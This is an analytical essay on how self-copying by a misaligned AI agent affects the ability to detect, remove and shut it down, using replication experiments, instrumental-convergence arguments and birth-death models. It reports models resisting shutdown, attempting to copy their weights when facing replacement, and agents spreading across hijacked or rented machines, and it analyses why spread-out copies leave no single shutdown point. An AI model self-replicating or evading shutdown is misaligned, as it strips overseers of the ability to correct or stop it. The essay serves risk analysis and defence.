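# Why self-copying changes the risk from a misaligned AI agent

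## What it means for an AI agent to copy itself

Self-copying, which much of the literature calls self-replication, means that an AI agent makes another working copy of itself. Computer viruses and worms have spread by copying themselves for decades. In AI safety, self-copying matters because it might weaken human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR all name it as a key ability in loss-of-control scenarios, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines these as scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

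An agent with a harmful aim may pose a different kind of problem once it can copy itself than while it runs in one place under one operator. Knowing what is copied helps explain the difference.

### The parts of an agent

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they largely determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the file can copy it like any other file. Some developers publish their weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the file on their own machines and let customers send and receive text through an interface called an API. An instance is one running copy of the model, with the weights loaded onto a machine's chips and processing some input. Thousands of instances can run from one file at once, and stopping an instance leaves the file untouched.

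A model alone only turns input into output. It becomes an agent through a scaffold, which is the software, instructions and saved notes around it. The scaffold passes the model's output to tools, feeds the results back and keeps this loop running. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the scaffold of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, as little more than a set of text files and conventions. At the start of every session, the agent reads a file that sets out its personality, values and communication style. With a scaffold, a model can have the abilities that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses to define an AI agent. It can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

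A misaligned agent is one that acts over many steps towards aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious. The philosopher David Thorstad recounts the case of an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that researchers disagree about whether misalignment is a property of goals or of behaviour. On a loose reading, the word covers very mild cases, such as a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much. We therefore can't tell from the label alone how much harm to expect.

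### A definition and four cases

An agent copies itself when its own actions bring about another working instance that can copy itself in turn. This definition excludes copies that people make and copies that can't copy themselves. It also excludes files on a disk, such as a stolen set of weights that nobody runs, because they are not a second agent, though they could become one.

Published definitions use different criteria. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to deploy its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. This definition is stricter about what the agent must copy, but it does not require the replica to be able to copy itself. Air and colleagues likewise count a run as a success once the replica answers requests, and treat further copying as a separate and harder test. But how quickly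 an agent can spread depends on whether its copies can also copy themselves. If every new copy makes two more, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 copies, whereas if only the original can copy itself, the number grows no faster than one agent can make them.

Four cases show where the definition bites.

| Case | Who decides on the copy | What the copy inherits | Can the copy copy again? |
|---|---|---|---|
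| An operator starts a thousand instances | The operator | Weights and scaffold, unchanged | No, the operator starts any further ones |
| An agent starts helpers inside its operator's system | The agent, within limits the operator sets | Usually the weights, often with only a task and a few notes | Only if the system lets helpers start full helpers of their own |
| An agent copies its scaffold and notes elsewhere but still calls a company's model | The agent, or a person who tells it to | Scaffold and notes; the weights stay with the company | Yes, as long as it can pay its way and some company serves it |
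| An agent sets up the weights themselves on other machines | The agent, or a person who tells it to | Weights, scaffold and instructions | Yes, given further machines |

When a company runs a thousand instances of a popular model to serve its users, the model is not copying itself, because the company started the instances. A flaw in the weights will be present in all thousand, which is a serious problem, but the company can also stop them.

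Helper agents are harder to classify. The *Singapore Consensus* includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition of an agent, so an agent that starts helpers may just be doing its job. A helper usually begins with an empty working memory and a narrow task, and if it stops when the task is done, no self-copying has occurred. But some operators may let a helper receive the full scaffold and start full helpers of its own. This meets the definition of self-copying, and it seems better to accept that than to revise the definition to exclude it. The agent has copied itself but has not escaped, because one operator can still turn off the whole system.

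The essay *Personality self-replicators* gives a harmless example of an agent copying its scaffold. A user, Alice, tells her OpenClaw agent to make a copy of itself with a hosting company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, installs the publicly available OpenClaw software there, copies its personality files across and starts the new instance. This counts as self-copying because the agent did the work, even though the idea was Alice's. The definition depends on who acts, and motive is a separate question. Air and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate propensity (whether a system seeks to copy itself) from capability (whether it would succeed if it tried).

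Copying an agent this way is easy because the files are small. *Personality self-replicators* estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. Even if history and to-do lists bring the total to a megabyte, a slow home connection can upload it in about a second. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, which is a million times as much and would take more than nine days to upload on the same connection. However, the copied agent still depends on somebody else's model. The company behind that model can refuse to serve the agent, although the agent may be able to switch to another provider.

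Copying the weights removes that dependence, because the copy then runs on its own machine and needs no outside model. That machine must be able to run the model. The smallest model that Air and colleagues tested has about 27 billion weights and ran on a single data-centre chip. In their tests, open-weight models managed the whole process on deliberately vulnerable machines, and some of the copies made further copies. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not copy themselves, because a model accessed through an API cannot transfer its own weights. They instead installed the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. This showed that they had the skill to copy a model, although the agent that ran afterwards was a different one.

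*Persona self-replication experiment* describes an intermediate case, in which a persona, a stable character that a model plays, ran on a version of GPT-4o that the experimenters had fine-tuned to support it. The persona directed its own transfer to ordinary GPT-4o and then to Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company. This copied the character without the weights, and the original had a hard time telling the offspring from itself. In each case, it is worth recording what passes from copy to copy, because only inherited traits can matter for evolution. It is probably not worth arguing about whether the result is "really" the same agent.

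### Self-improvement and worms

Self-copying is easy to confuse with self-improvement. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016) distinguishes them using a chess-playing machine, which would have reason to copy itself to play more chess and to improve its algorithms to play better chess. Self-improvement changes the agent and may leave only one of it, while copying produces more agents without changing the original. Self-improvement can also threaten the agent's own aims. Omohundro (2009) warned in *AGI-08 Talk* that a change that subtly altered a system's goals would, judged by its present goals, spoil its behaviour for the whole of its future, so a system has reason to be careful about rewriting itself. Making an exact copy carries no such risk. The distinction is less clear when a model helps to build its successor, which is a new version but also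 partly a continuation of the model.

A conventional computer worm copies itself, and its copies do the same, but it runs the same fixed instructions on every machine. Once someone fixes the vulnerability it relies on, the worm can't spread further until its author rewrites it. An agent can look for another way in. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues ran, each machine had a different weakness, and the single instruction given at the start contained nothing about the later ones. But a worm is small and can run on ordinary machines, while an agent's weights need expensive hardware. In a hybrid of the two, a piece of text gets applications built on language models to pass it along, so the text spreads without any agent copying itself.

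### Why an agent might copy itself without being told to

In the paper that started this discussion, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI agent can try to spread without anyone giving it that aim. His opening example is a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines and "make copies of itself".

The robot's aim is to win games of chess, and it can't win any if someone switches it off, so it has reason to stay on. It also has reason to keep a second copy elsewhere in case the first is lost. Damage tends to strike in one place, so spreading copies out makes the loss of any one "less catastrophic", as Omohundro (2013) puts it in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Two robots can also play more chess than one. Copies need machines to run on, which gives the robot a reason to acquire machines. The same reasoning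 applies to almost any other aim.

Bostrom (2012) gave the general version of this argument its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The argument is that some intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. It doesn't assume a fear of death. Bostrom argues that even an agent designed to place no value on its own survival would have a reason to keep existing so that it can carry out its goal. He adds that for software that can copy itself exactly, keeping a particular instance running may not matter much, as long as something with the same goal continues. Omohundro still expects copies to protect themselves, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. On both views, a spare copy is useful to the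 agent. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a recent restatement, describes an AI that secretly runs a copy of itself, which will continue if people shut down the original.

The main objection is that an agent may have a reason to do something and still not do it. Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims, that certain things would help agents reach their goals and that agents will therefore pursue them, and argues that the second does not follow from the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent may likewise have several goals, and respect for human wishes may be one of them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises the same objection to the argument that agents will try to preserve themselves.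 He argues that what helps with one goal may hinder the agent's goals as a whole, and that the argument doesn't specify what those goals are or how much each one matters to the agent.

This is a good objection, and Omohundro partly grants it, since his "drives" are only tendencies that operate unless something counteracts them. But Thorstad mainly targets the claim that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument here only has to show that an agent would put a spare copy on a rented server, which is a much smaller step, and scruples that rule out bank robbery might not rule it out. The argument can reasonably be read as making unprompted copying unsurprising in an agent that gives little weight to human permission, though it doesn't establish how common such agents will be. Gallow uses decision theory to reach a somewhat similar conclusion in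 *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the "goals" of digital systems are narrow, context-dependent targets with no wish for self-preservation behind them, and that a model does nothing unless prompted. This only partly answers Bostrom, because the instrumental argument doesn't require such a wish. The objection has some force for short tasks, because an aim that expires in an hour gives an agent little reason to arrange for its survival next year. It has less force for agents with long-running aims, and Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

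Experiments provide only indirect evidence on this. In the most detailed test of self-preservation that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, now some generations old, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% or less for two of them but was still 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore looks like a model finishing the job it was given. On self-copying, Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which over half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure, and other work in which models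 sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they faced replacement.

An AI agent may copy itself without an instrumental reason. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned that "I" means the weights, others the model family, the goal or the preferences, all of which can exist in many places at once. The dialogues expressed no wish for copies or anything else. These versions approved copying themselves 42% to 53% of the time when the copy would do nothing for the task, compared with 15% for the models without this training. However, approval for copying an unrelated system also rose, from zero to between 16% and 29%, so more than half of the increase in each version was a general tolerance of copying, not specific to the self. The models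 were also only answering multiple-choice scenarios, with no tools and no access to their own weights.

### Three claims about the difference copying makes

A misaligned agent that copies itself, for whatever reason, may be worse than the same agent in one place. One claim is that copying makes an error harder to undo, because correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. This requires only that the copies exist.

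Copying can also leave no shutdown point, meaning no person, organisation or machine whose single action would stop every copy. This requires the copies to be spread across places that no single party controls, though they can be identical. A thousand helper copies in one company's data centre would still have a shutdown point, because the company could stop them all.

The last claim is that natural selection will favour copies that resist control. For this to happen, the copies must differ, they must pass their differences on to their own copies, and those differences must affect how many descendants survive. Identical copies would not evolve, however many there were. Some authors go further and argue that selection would make AI agents selfish, in the sense of spreading at the expense of others. That requires the same conditions, and also an environment in which selfish agents leave more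 surviving descendants.

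## How copying makes an error harder to undo

An error is reversible to the extent that people can get back to the state before it. This depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how much time, effort and money it takes, which can vary independently. Restoring a deleted file from a backup is easy and almost certain to work. Rebuilding a hospital's computer network from scratch will also work, but it may take months.

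Suppose a company runs one instance of an agent to manage customer accounts, and a flaw from training leads it to close accounts it should have left open. Once someone notices, the company stops the instance, restores the accounts from a backup, and either returns to an earlier version of the weights or retrains the model. This might take a week and will very probably succeed. Some of the damage may still be permanent, with or without copying, because customers who left may not come back and nobody can unsend a confidential email. But the company at least knows that the agent has stopped, because there was only one instance.

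### Removing every copy

Now suppose there are many copies, and a clean-up removes each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of removing all *n* copies is 0.99ⁿ, which is 99% for one copy, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. On average, a clean-up of 1,000 copies leaves ten running, and any one of them could rebuild the rest. A 99% chance of removing all 1,000 would require a clean-up that misses only about one copy in 100,000.

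If the copies that survive a sweep stay put, repeating the sweep can remove them. A second sweep at the same odds raises the chance of having removed all thousand copies to 90%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. A large number of copies therefore mostly means more work, if nothing else changes. Repeated sweeps work less well if the survivors copy themselves in between, or if the first sweep missed them for a reason that still holds, such as a better hiding place.

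The calculation also assumes that the removals are independent, and often they aren't. If one operator can correct every instance by replacing a single file, and this works 99% of the time, the chance of complete success is 99% whether there is one copy or a thousand. With a thousand copies, the average number of survivors is still ten, but there is now a 99% chance that none survive and a 1% chance that they all do. If the copies are instead spread evenly over ten hosting companies, and each company has a 99% chance of clearing all of its copies and otherwise clears none, the chance of clearing everything is 90%, because ten separate removals have to succeed.

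Designers can make removals correlated on purpose. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the Broadcast Architecture, a proposal of this kind by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. Tiny self-copying machines would not carry the codes they need for copying and would have to fetch them from one secure server. Closing the server would end all further copying, though the existing machines might carry on for a while. A company has similar power over agents that copy only their scaffolds and still call its model, but not over agents that copy the weights. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) states that replication matters for loss of control because it lets an agent spread beyond its developer's infrastructure. Removal then depends on whoever controls the other machines.

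### Many copies are easier to notice

Copying also makes it harder for an agent to stay hidden. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of attracting attention, there is a 63% chance that someone notices at least one of 100 copies. The table combines the two effects, assuming that defenders who notice any copy then try to remove them all.

| Copies | Chance that someone notices at least one | Chance that one clean-up removes all | Chance of both |
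|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

With these numbers, a hidden agent is more likely to be completely removed if it has made 100 copies than if it has made none. The chance peaks at 25%, with about 69 copies, then falls. The exact figures depend on the assumed 1% and 99%, but the pattern is more general. A little copying can expose an agent, while a lot of copying makes it easy to find but very hard to eliminate.

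The detection figures may be too hopeful, because the copies are alike. If a monitoring system can't recognise one copy, it may not recognise any, and the chance of noticing a hundred could be close to the chance of noticing one. But defenders who have caught one copy know what to look for in the rest. Tests of self-copying may also understate what defenders can do, because Air and colleagues used deliberately vulnerable machines. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results to look far less scary in a business with "even a medium level of monitoring".

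### The cost of delay

A misaligned agent may make more copies of itself before anyone notices it. William Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, estimate that an agent spreading across household devices such as Android TV boxes might have a doubling time of days. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of copies doubles every three days and that each copy has a 1% chance per day of being noticed. An agent that never copied itself would have an even chance of going unnoticed for 69 days. With copying, the chance that no copy has been noticed falls to 50% after about 12 days, when there are roughly 17 copies.

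The defenders still have the advantage at this point, since a clean-up that catches each copy with probability 0.99 has an 84% chance of removing all 17. But if they need nine more days to organise it, there will be about 136 copies and the chance will drop to 25%. The same delay with a single agent would allow nine more days of harm but would not change the chance of removing it.

The harm also adds up faster. In thirty days, a lineage that doubles every three days grows to 1,024 copies, which together have been active for about 4,400 days, compared with thirty for a single agent. Such growth can't continue for long because the copies would run out of suitable machines, though that limit could still be very high.

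### When copying outpaces removal

A simple model of births and deaths, which biologists use for cells and epidemiologists for infections, shows what happens when copying and removal happen together. Each copy makes new copies at the copying rate, *b*, and defenders stop each copy at the removal rate, *r*. If *r* is 0.5 per day, a copy lasts two days on average. The model assumes that all copies have the same rates and that what happens to one doesn't affect the others.

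If *b* is greater than *r*, the lineage tends to grow, but it may still die out through luck while it is small. To find the chance, call it *q* for a lineage that starts with one copy. The first thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability *r*/(*b* + *r*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*). Removal ends the lineage. Copying leaves two copies, each of which starts a lineage of its own, and both have to die out, which has probability *q*². This gives

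*q* = *r*/(*b* + *r*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *r*).

The equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *r*/*b*. The smaller one is correct, so when *b* exceeds *r*, a single copy's lineage dies out with probability *r*/*b*. For *n* copies the probability is (*r*/*b*)^*n*, because all *n* separate lineages have to die out. *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* applies the same reasoning to outbreaks, writing *r*/*b* as 1/*R*₀, where *R*₀ is the average number of people each patient infects. For an agent, *R*₀ is the average number of copies each copy makes before someone stops it.

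If copying is one and a half times as fast as removal, a lineage of one copy has a 67% chance of dying out, while a lineage of ten has a 1.7% chance, even though the defenders are equally quick in both cases. An inadequate response will often succeed by luck early on, so a few easy successes are weak evidence that the response is adequate.

An experiment with cancer cells shows a similar contrast. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity*, started 80 cultures with a single leukaemia cell each, 80 with four cells and 80 with ten. Of the single-cell cultures, 14 died out, while every culture that began with four or ten cells grew exponentially. If each single cell has a 17.5% chance of leaving no descendants, the chance that four independent cells all leave none is less than one in a thousand, so the result fits the formula.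 But the cells did not all grow at the same rate. Four more of the single-cell cultures survived without growing exponentially, and when the researchers moved cells from faster and slower cultures into fresh dishes, the difference in speed persisted. Starting with more cells therefore also helped by making it more likely that at least one would grow fast. The simple model leaves out such differences, and it is only a first approximation for AI agents too.

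Nobody has measured *b* and *r* for AI agents outside the laboratory, but the obstacles to copying there still seem large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In Anthropic's later experiment, the agent that managed the whole sequence ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* puts its size at 744 billion weights, far too large for the devices it was spreading to. The agent reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, but installed a much smaller model on them instead of itself. Small models fit on cheap hardware but run slowly. Fifteen TV boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day.

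These obstacles are shrinking. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for the later Claude Opus 4.6, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news report that draws on TechCrunch. According to the same report, engineers have so far contained incidents with escaping agents by switching the models off. This is good evidence that shutdown works on agents with no working copies elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that it would work on agents that have them.

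### When removal outpaces copying

If *b* is less than *r*, the lineage is certain to die out eventually. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) gives this result for a more general model, in which one individual can produce several offspring at once. In that model too, removals only need to outnumber additions on average. Defenders can therefore eliminate the lineage without finding every copy in one sweep, as long as they keep removing copies faster than the copies replace themselves.

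Removing every copy may take a long time even when removal is faster than copying. If there are 1,000 copies, and each is removed at a rate of 0.5 per day and copies itself at a rate of 0.4 per day, it takes about 57 days to reach an even chance that none are left. If they couldn't copy themselves, it would take about 15 days at the same removal rate. A team that stops after a month because few copies seem to be left may have to start again.

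The result also assumes that no copies arrive from outside. Suppose a source adds *s* new copies a day, perhaps people who keep launching the agent because they find it useful or want it to cause damage. Air and colleagues expect that even groups with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-copying agents. The population then settles around an average, *m*, at which additions balance removals. The source and the copying together add *s* + *bm* copies a day and the defenders remove *rm*, so *m* = *s*/(*r* − *b*). With ten outside copies a day, a removal rate of 0.5 and a copying rate of 0.4, the average is 10/(0.5 − 0.4) = 100.

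*Parameter estimation for a hidden linear birth and death process with immigration* (Bouzalmat, de Saporta and Manou-Abi, 2023) applies this model to typhoid on the island of Mayotte. People catch the disease from one another and from contaminated water or food, which is the outside source. Isolating patients counts as removal. Cases grow exponentially if infections between people outpace isolation. Otherwise, they settle into a steady pattern but keep returning for as long as the contamination lasts. *On the balance between Emigration and Immigration as Random Walks* (2023) finds the same in a related model, where a steady inflow sustains a population that would otherwise have died out.

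In the numerical example, either raising the removal rate from 0.5 to 0.6 or halving the source cuts the average population in half, to 50. Closing the source completely lets the population die out. Small changes matter most when the copying and removal rates are nearly equal. With a removal rate of 0.41, the same ten new copies a day sustain an average population of 1,000.

Defenders would also face a practical problem, because they would know how many copies they had stopped but not how many were left. Health authorities in Mayotte have the same problem with infections, since they know only how many new patients they have isolated. Bouzalmat and colleagues found a way to estimate all three rates from such counts, and something similar might work for AI agents. But the method assumes constant rates, and an agent may change its behaviour once the removals begin.

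### Stored copies

In the basic model, a lineage that reaches zero running copies stays at zero. A real agent may return, because its weights and scaffold may survive in a server backup or on a machine that was off during the clean-up, and a person or an automatic recovery system can start them again. If 200 stored copies each have a one in a thousand chance per day of being restarted, a new instance appears about every five days. At the rates in the earlier example, that is enough to sustain an average of two running copies indefinitely.

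Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public hub. The weights may therefore not need to survive in hiding. An agent built on an open-weight model needs to preserve only its scaffold and notes, which are small enough to store almost anywhere. Deleting the weights from every infected machine would then achieve little, and removing them from the hub would not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

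Organisations can also lose track of copies they started themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of instances that an organisation believes it has decommissioned. These instances keep using resources and taking actions that others can still attribute to the organisation, but nobody oversees them. The operator has the authority to stop them but doesn't know they are still running.

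Stored copies can also make an error easier to undo. An operator who has kept an earlier, sound version of the weights can restore it in minutes and avoid what could be a long retraining. An error becomes hard to undo when a copy of the faulty version is stored somewhere the operator can't reach or doesn't know about.

### One flaw in every copy

Exact copies of an agent share every mistake. Suppose an agent behaves well except in one unusual situation, which a single copy would meet about once in ten years. If a thousand copies do the same kind of work, one of them will meet it about every four days. If the situation arises everywhere at once, for example because a widely used website changes its format, all thousand may fail together. The copies also can't be relied on to check one another, because they have the same blind spots. Agreement among ten copies is therefore less convincing than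 agreement among ten independent experts.

A flaw shared by many copies has some advantages for whoever has to fix it. A thousand copies produce evidence of the flaw much sooner than one does, and a diagnosis made on one applies to the rest. When a single operator runs them all, the repair is no harder than for one instance, since the same corrected weights work for every copy. However, the copies do more damage before the repair than a single instance would.

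Retraining is the main remedy for a single faulty AI agent. If the agent has copied itself to machines outside the operator's reach, the operator can still retrain the original, but the other copies stay faulty. A misaligned agent might also have a reason to refuse retraining if it would change the agent's aims.

### Bill Joy's argument and two replies

The best-known argument that copying creates a new kind of danger predates today's AI agents. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines. He argued that, unlike earlier technologies, all three could amplify harm by copying themselves: a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". He added that building them might require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely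 guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale programmes. Joy did not believe that defensive shields would work in time, or that they would be safe if they did. He concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

The damage from a bomb is at least as permanent as anything a rogue program is likely to do, but a self-copying program can keep multiplying while people decide how to respond, and a bomb can't. Joy's distinction between old and new weapons is less clear than he suggests, because a contagious biological weapon also multiplies. He groups biological weapons with the older ones because they take effort to make, but whether anyone can contain them afterwards is a separate question.

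Joy also feared physical replication much more than replication in software. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, and he wrote that replication there is at worst a nuisance that disables a machine or a network. His argument therefore applies to AI agents only if copies running on ordinary computers can do serious harm, for example by stealing money or attacking infrastructure. That is much easier to imagine of agents that can already break into computers than of the software of 2000.

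John Seely Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that replication depends on an environment, which people can change. They compared Joy with Thomas Malthus, whose reasoning implied a 256-fold rise in population by 2000, when the actual rise was about sixfold. Their example of replication out of control was an Australasian seaweed that escaped from aquarium outlet pipes and spread off France and California. It flourished because it had no predators there and because the seaweeds it displaced, unlike people, can't organise against it. They added that the networks that spread computer viruses also spread the countermeasures.

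In terms of the birth-death model, Brown and Duguid's point is that people can change both *b* and *r*. Securing devices lowers the copying rate, and better monitoring raises the removal rate. This is right, and it is a good reason not to treat runaway growth as inevitable. But their confidence rested partly on how limited machines were at the time. They cited Merkle's view that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled environments, and they thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the learning and common sense of a five-year-old. An AI agent's environment consists of ordinary computers that people maintain for their own purposes. Zhou and Freeman expect that such an agent, unlike conventional malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

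Changing the environment can also do harm. Brown and Duguid note that users can always disconnect from a network, but they acknowledge that it can be hard to cleanse an environment without destroying it, as in the treatment of cancer. Disconnecting a household oven does little harm, but disconnecting a hospital or a bank might do more damage than the agent would. A society might therefore decide against disconnecting them even if doing so had a good chance of removing every copy.

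Kurzweil shared Joy's concern about self-copying technologies but opposed giving up whole fields of research, citing computer viruses as a test case. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they infected. People developed defences in response, and he estimated the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and communication links. He expected a much stronger response to anything deadlier.

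The example is better evidence that copying can be contained than that it can be reversed. The defences kept viruses at a tolerable level but did not eliminate them. Kurzweil observed that more people are willing to write and release viruses because viruses rarely kill anyone. Those people are the source *s* in the model, and they keep the virus population above zero however good the defences become. A low, steady level of infection is acceptable when each virus does little harm, so the same outcome with a misaligned agent would be acceptable only if the few copies still running could also do little harm.

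## Why there may be no single place to switch the copies off

A clean-up is far more reliable when there is a shutdown point (a single person, organisation or machine that can stop every copy). A company that can stop only 990 of 1,000 copies is not a shutdown point, because the other ten could rebuild the rest.

Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic warned about AI agents that take over networks of internet-connected devices, where "there's no centralised point to shut off". It also cites an expert who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Whether a shutdown point exists depends on what the copies need to keep running and who supplies it.

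### What a running copy depends on

A running copy needs a model, a machine to host its scaffold, processors to do the model's calculations, and electricity. It usually also needs a network connection, and money if anyone charges for the rest. If a copy loses any of these and can't get a replacement from someone else, it stops or can't do much. A party is a shutdown point only if, for every copy, it controls something that copy needs and can't replace.

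If no single party can stop every copy, it still matters how few parties could do so together. Suppose 3,000 copies run on machines with 3,000 different owners, who buy internet access from 60 companies in 12 countries. Acting against every copy would take decisions by all 3,000 owners, all 60 companies, or all 12 governments, if each government has the legal power to order disconnections and is willing to use it. Fewer parties are easier to coordinate, but each also controls the connections of many people who have nothing to do with the agent. An internet company can disconnect a single household only if it knows which one. A copy that holds its own weights would keep running after losing its connection, though it couldn't spread or affect much beyond its own machine.

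Some of these controls also work faster than others. Cutting the power stops a copy at once, but freezing the bank account that pays for its server stops it only when the prepaid rent runs out, which might take weeks. A chip maker can refuse to sell more processors, but it generally can't switch off the ones it has already sold.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides copying into similar parts. An agent has to obtain resources, get hold of the weights, set them up on new computers and keep them running there. In 2025 the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks. The models could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies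 that would last. Identity checks let a hosting company block a copy before it starts running, which is much easier than finding it later.

### Two lineages compared

Imagine two lineages descended from similar agents. In the first, every copy has its own cheap server but calls the same hosted model. In the second, every copy runs openly available weights on machines with many owners in several countries.

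| What a copy needs | First lineage: one hosted model | Second lineage: open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One provider serves it to every copy | Each copy has the file on its own machine |
| Hosting | Cheap servers from many companies | More powerful machines with many owners |
| Processors | The provider's processors run the model | Each copy needs its own |
| Electricity | Mostly the provider's data centres | Many separate supplies |
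| Network access | Needed for every step | Needed for acting elsewhere and for spreading |
| Money | Server rent and a fee for every call | Server rent, or nothing on a hijacked machine |

The provider can shut down the first lineage, however many servers the copies occupy. It can block the accounts that the copies use, which does little harm to anyone else, but it has to identify every such account, and a copy may be able to open a new one. It can also withdraw the model from everyone, which stops all the copies, including those nobody has found, but cuts off every other customer. If millions of people use the model, the provider would probably try blocking accounts for some time before withdrawing it.

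The copies may also not all stay on the model they started with. If a few can switch to another company's model, both companies have to act to stop them all, and if a few can install open weights, no company can stop them all. The copies that survive a shutdown will be the ones that could switch, so shutdowns would select for that ability. Switching to open weights would make the copies less capable, but perhaps not by much. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months.

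In the table, no one has control over the whole second lineage. Air and colleagues write that an agent spreading in this way "cannot be contained at a single point". In their longest chain, an agent copied itself across four machines from three hosting companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. No single hosting company could have stopped the agent on all four machines. The researchers could, because they had rented every machine, and they ended the experiment after the third copy. If a lineage spread across hijacked machines, there would be no single customer who could shut them all down.

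Even when a model's weights are open, there may still be a single place to switch the copies off, because they may all be in one data centre. Copies can also share a dependency that is easy to overlook, such as one payment account or one company that hosts most of them. Looking for these dependencies is one of the more useful things a defender could do early on, while the copies are still few and similar.

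### How much hardware a copy needs

A copy that runs its own weights needs enough memory to hold them. The memory required is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the bytes used to store each one. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A common data-centre processor has 80 GB of memory, so this model needs at least 13 of them. A model with thirty billion parameters at half a byte each fills only 15 GB, which fits on one consumer graphics card. Storing each parameter in fewer bytes is called quantisation, and it usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

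These figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The largest model that Air and colleagues got to copy itself has 122 billion parameters, and its weights fill about 119 GB. It ran on two 80 GB processors, which left 41 GB for everything else.

The cost of running each copy also depends on the hardware. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for the two processors, or $120 to $192 a day. Their smaller models ran on a single, older processor for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. At the same price per processor as the two-processor set-up, the trillion-parameter model would cost $780 to $1,248 a day. A lineage of 1,000 small copies on rented machines would need $24,000 to $48,000 a day, and a copy that couldn't pay its share would stop running without anyone having to find it. On hijacked machines the owners pay, so money doesn't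 limit the copies, but the owners have a reason to find out what is using their processors.

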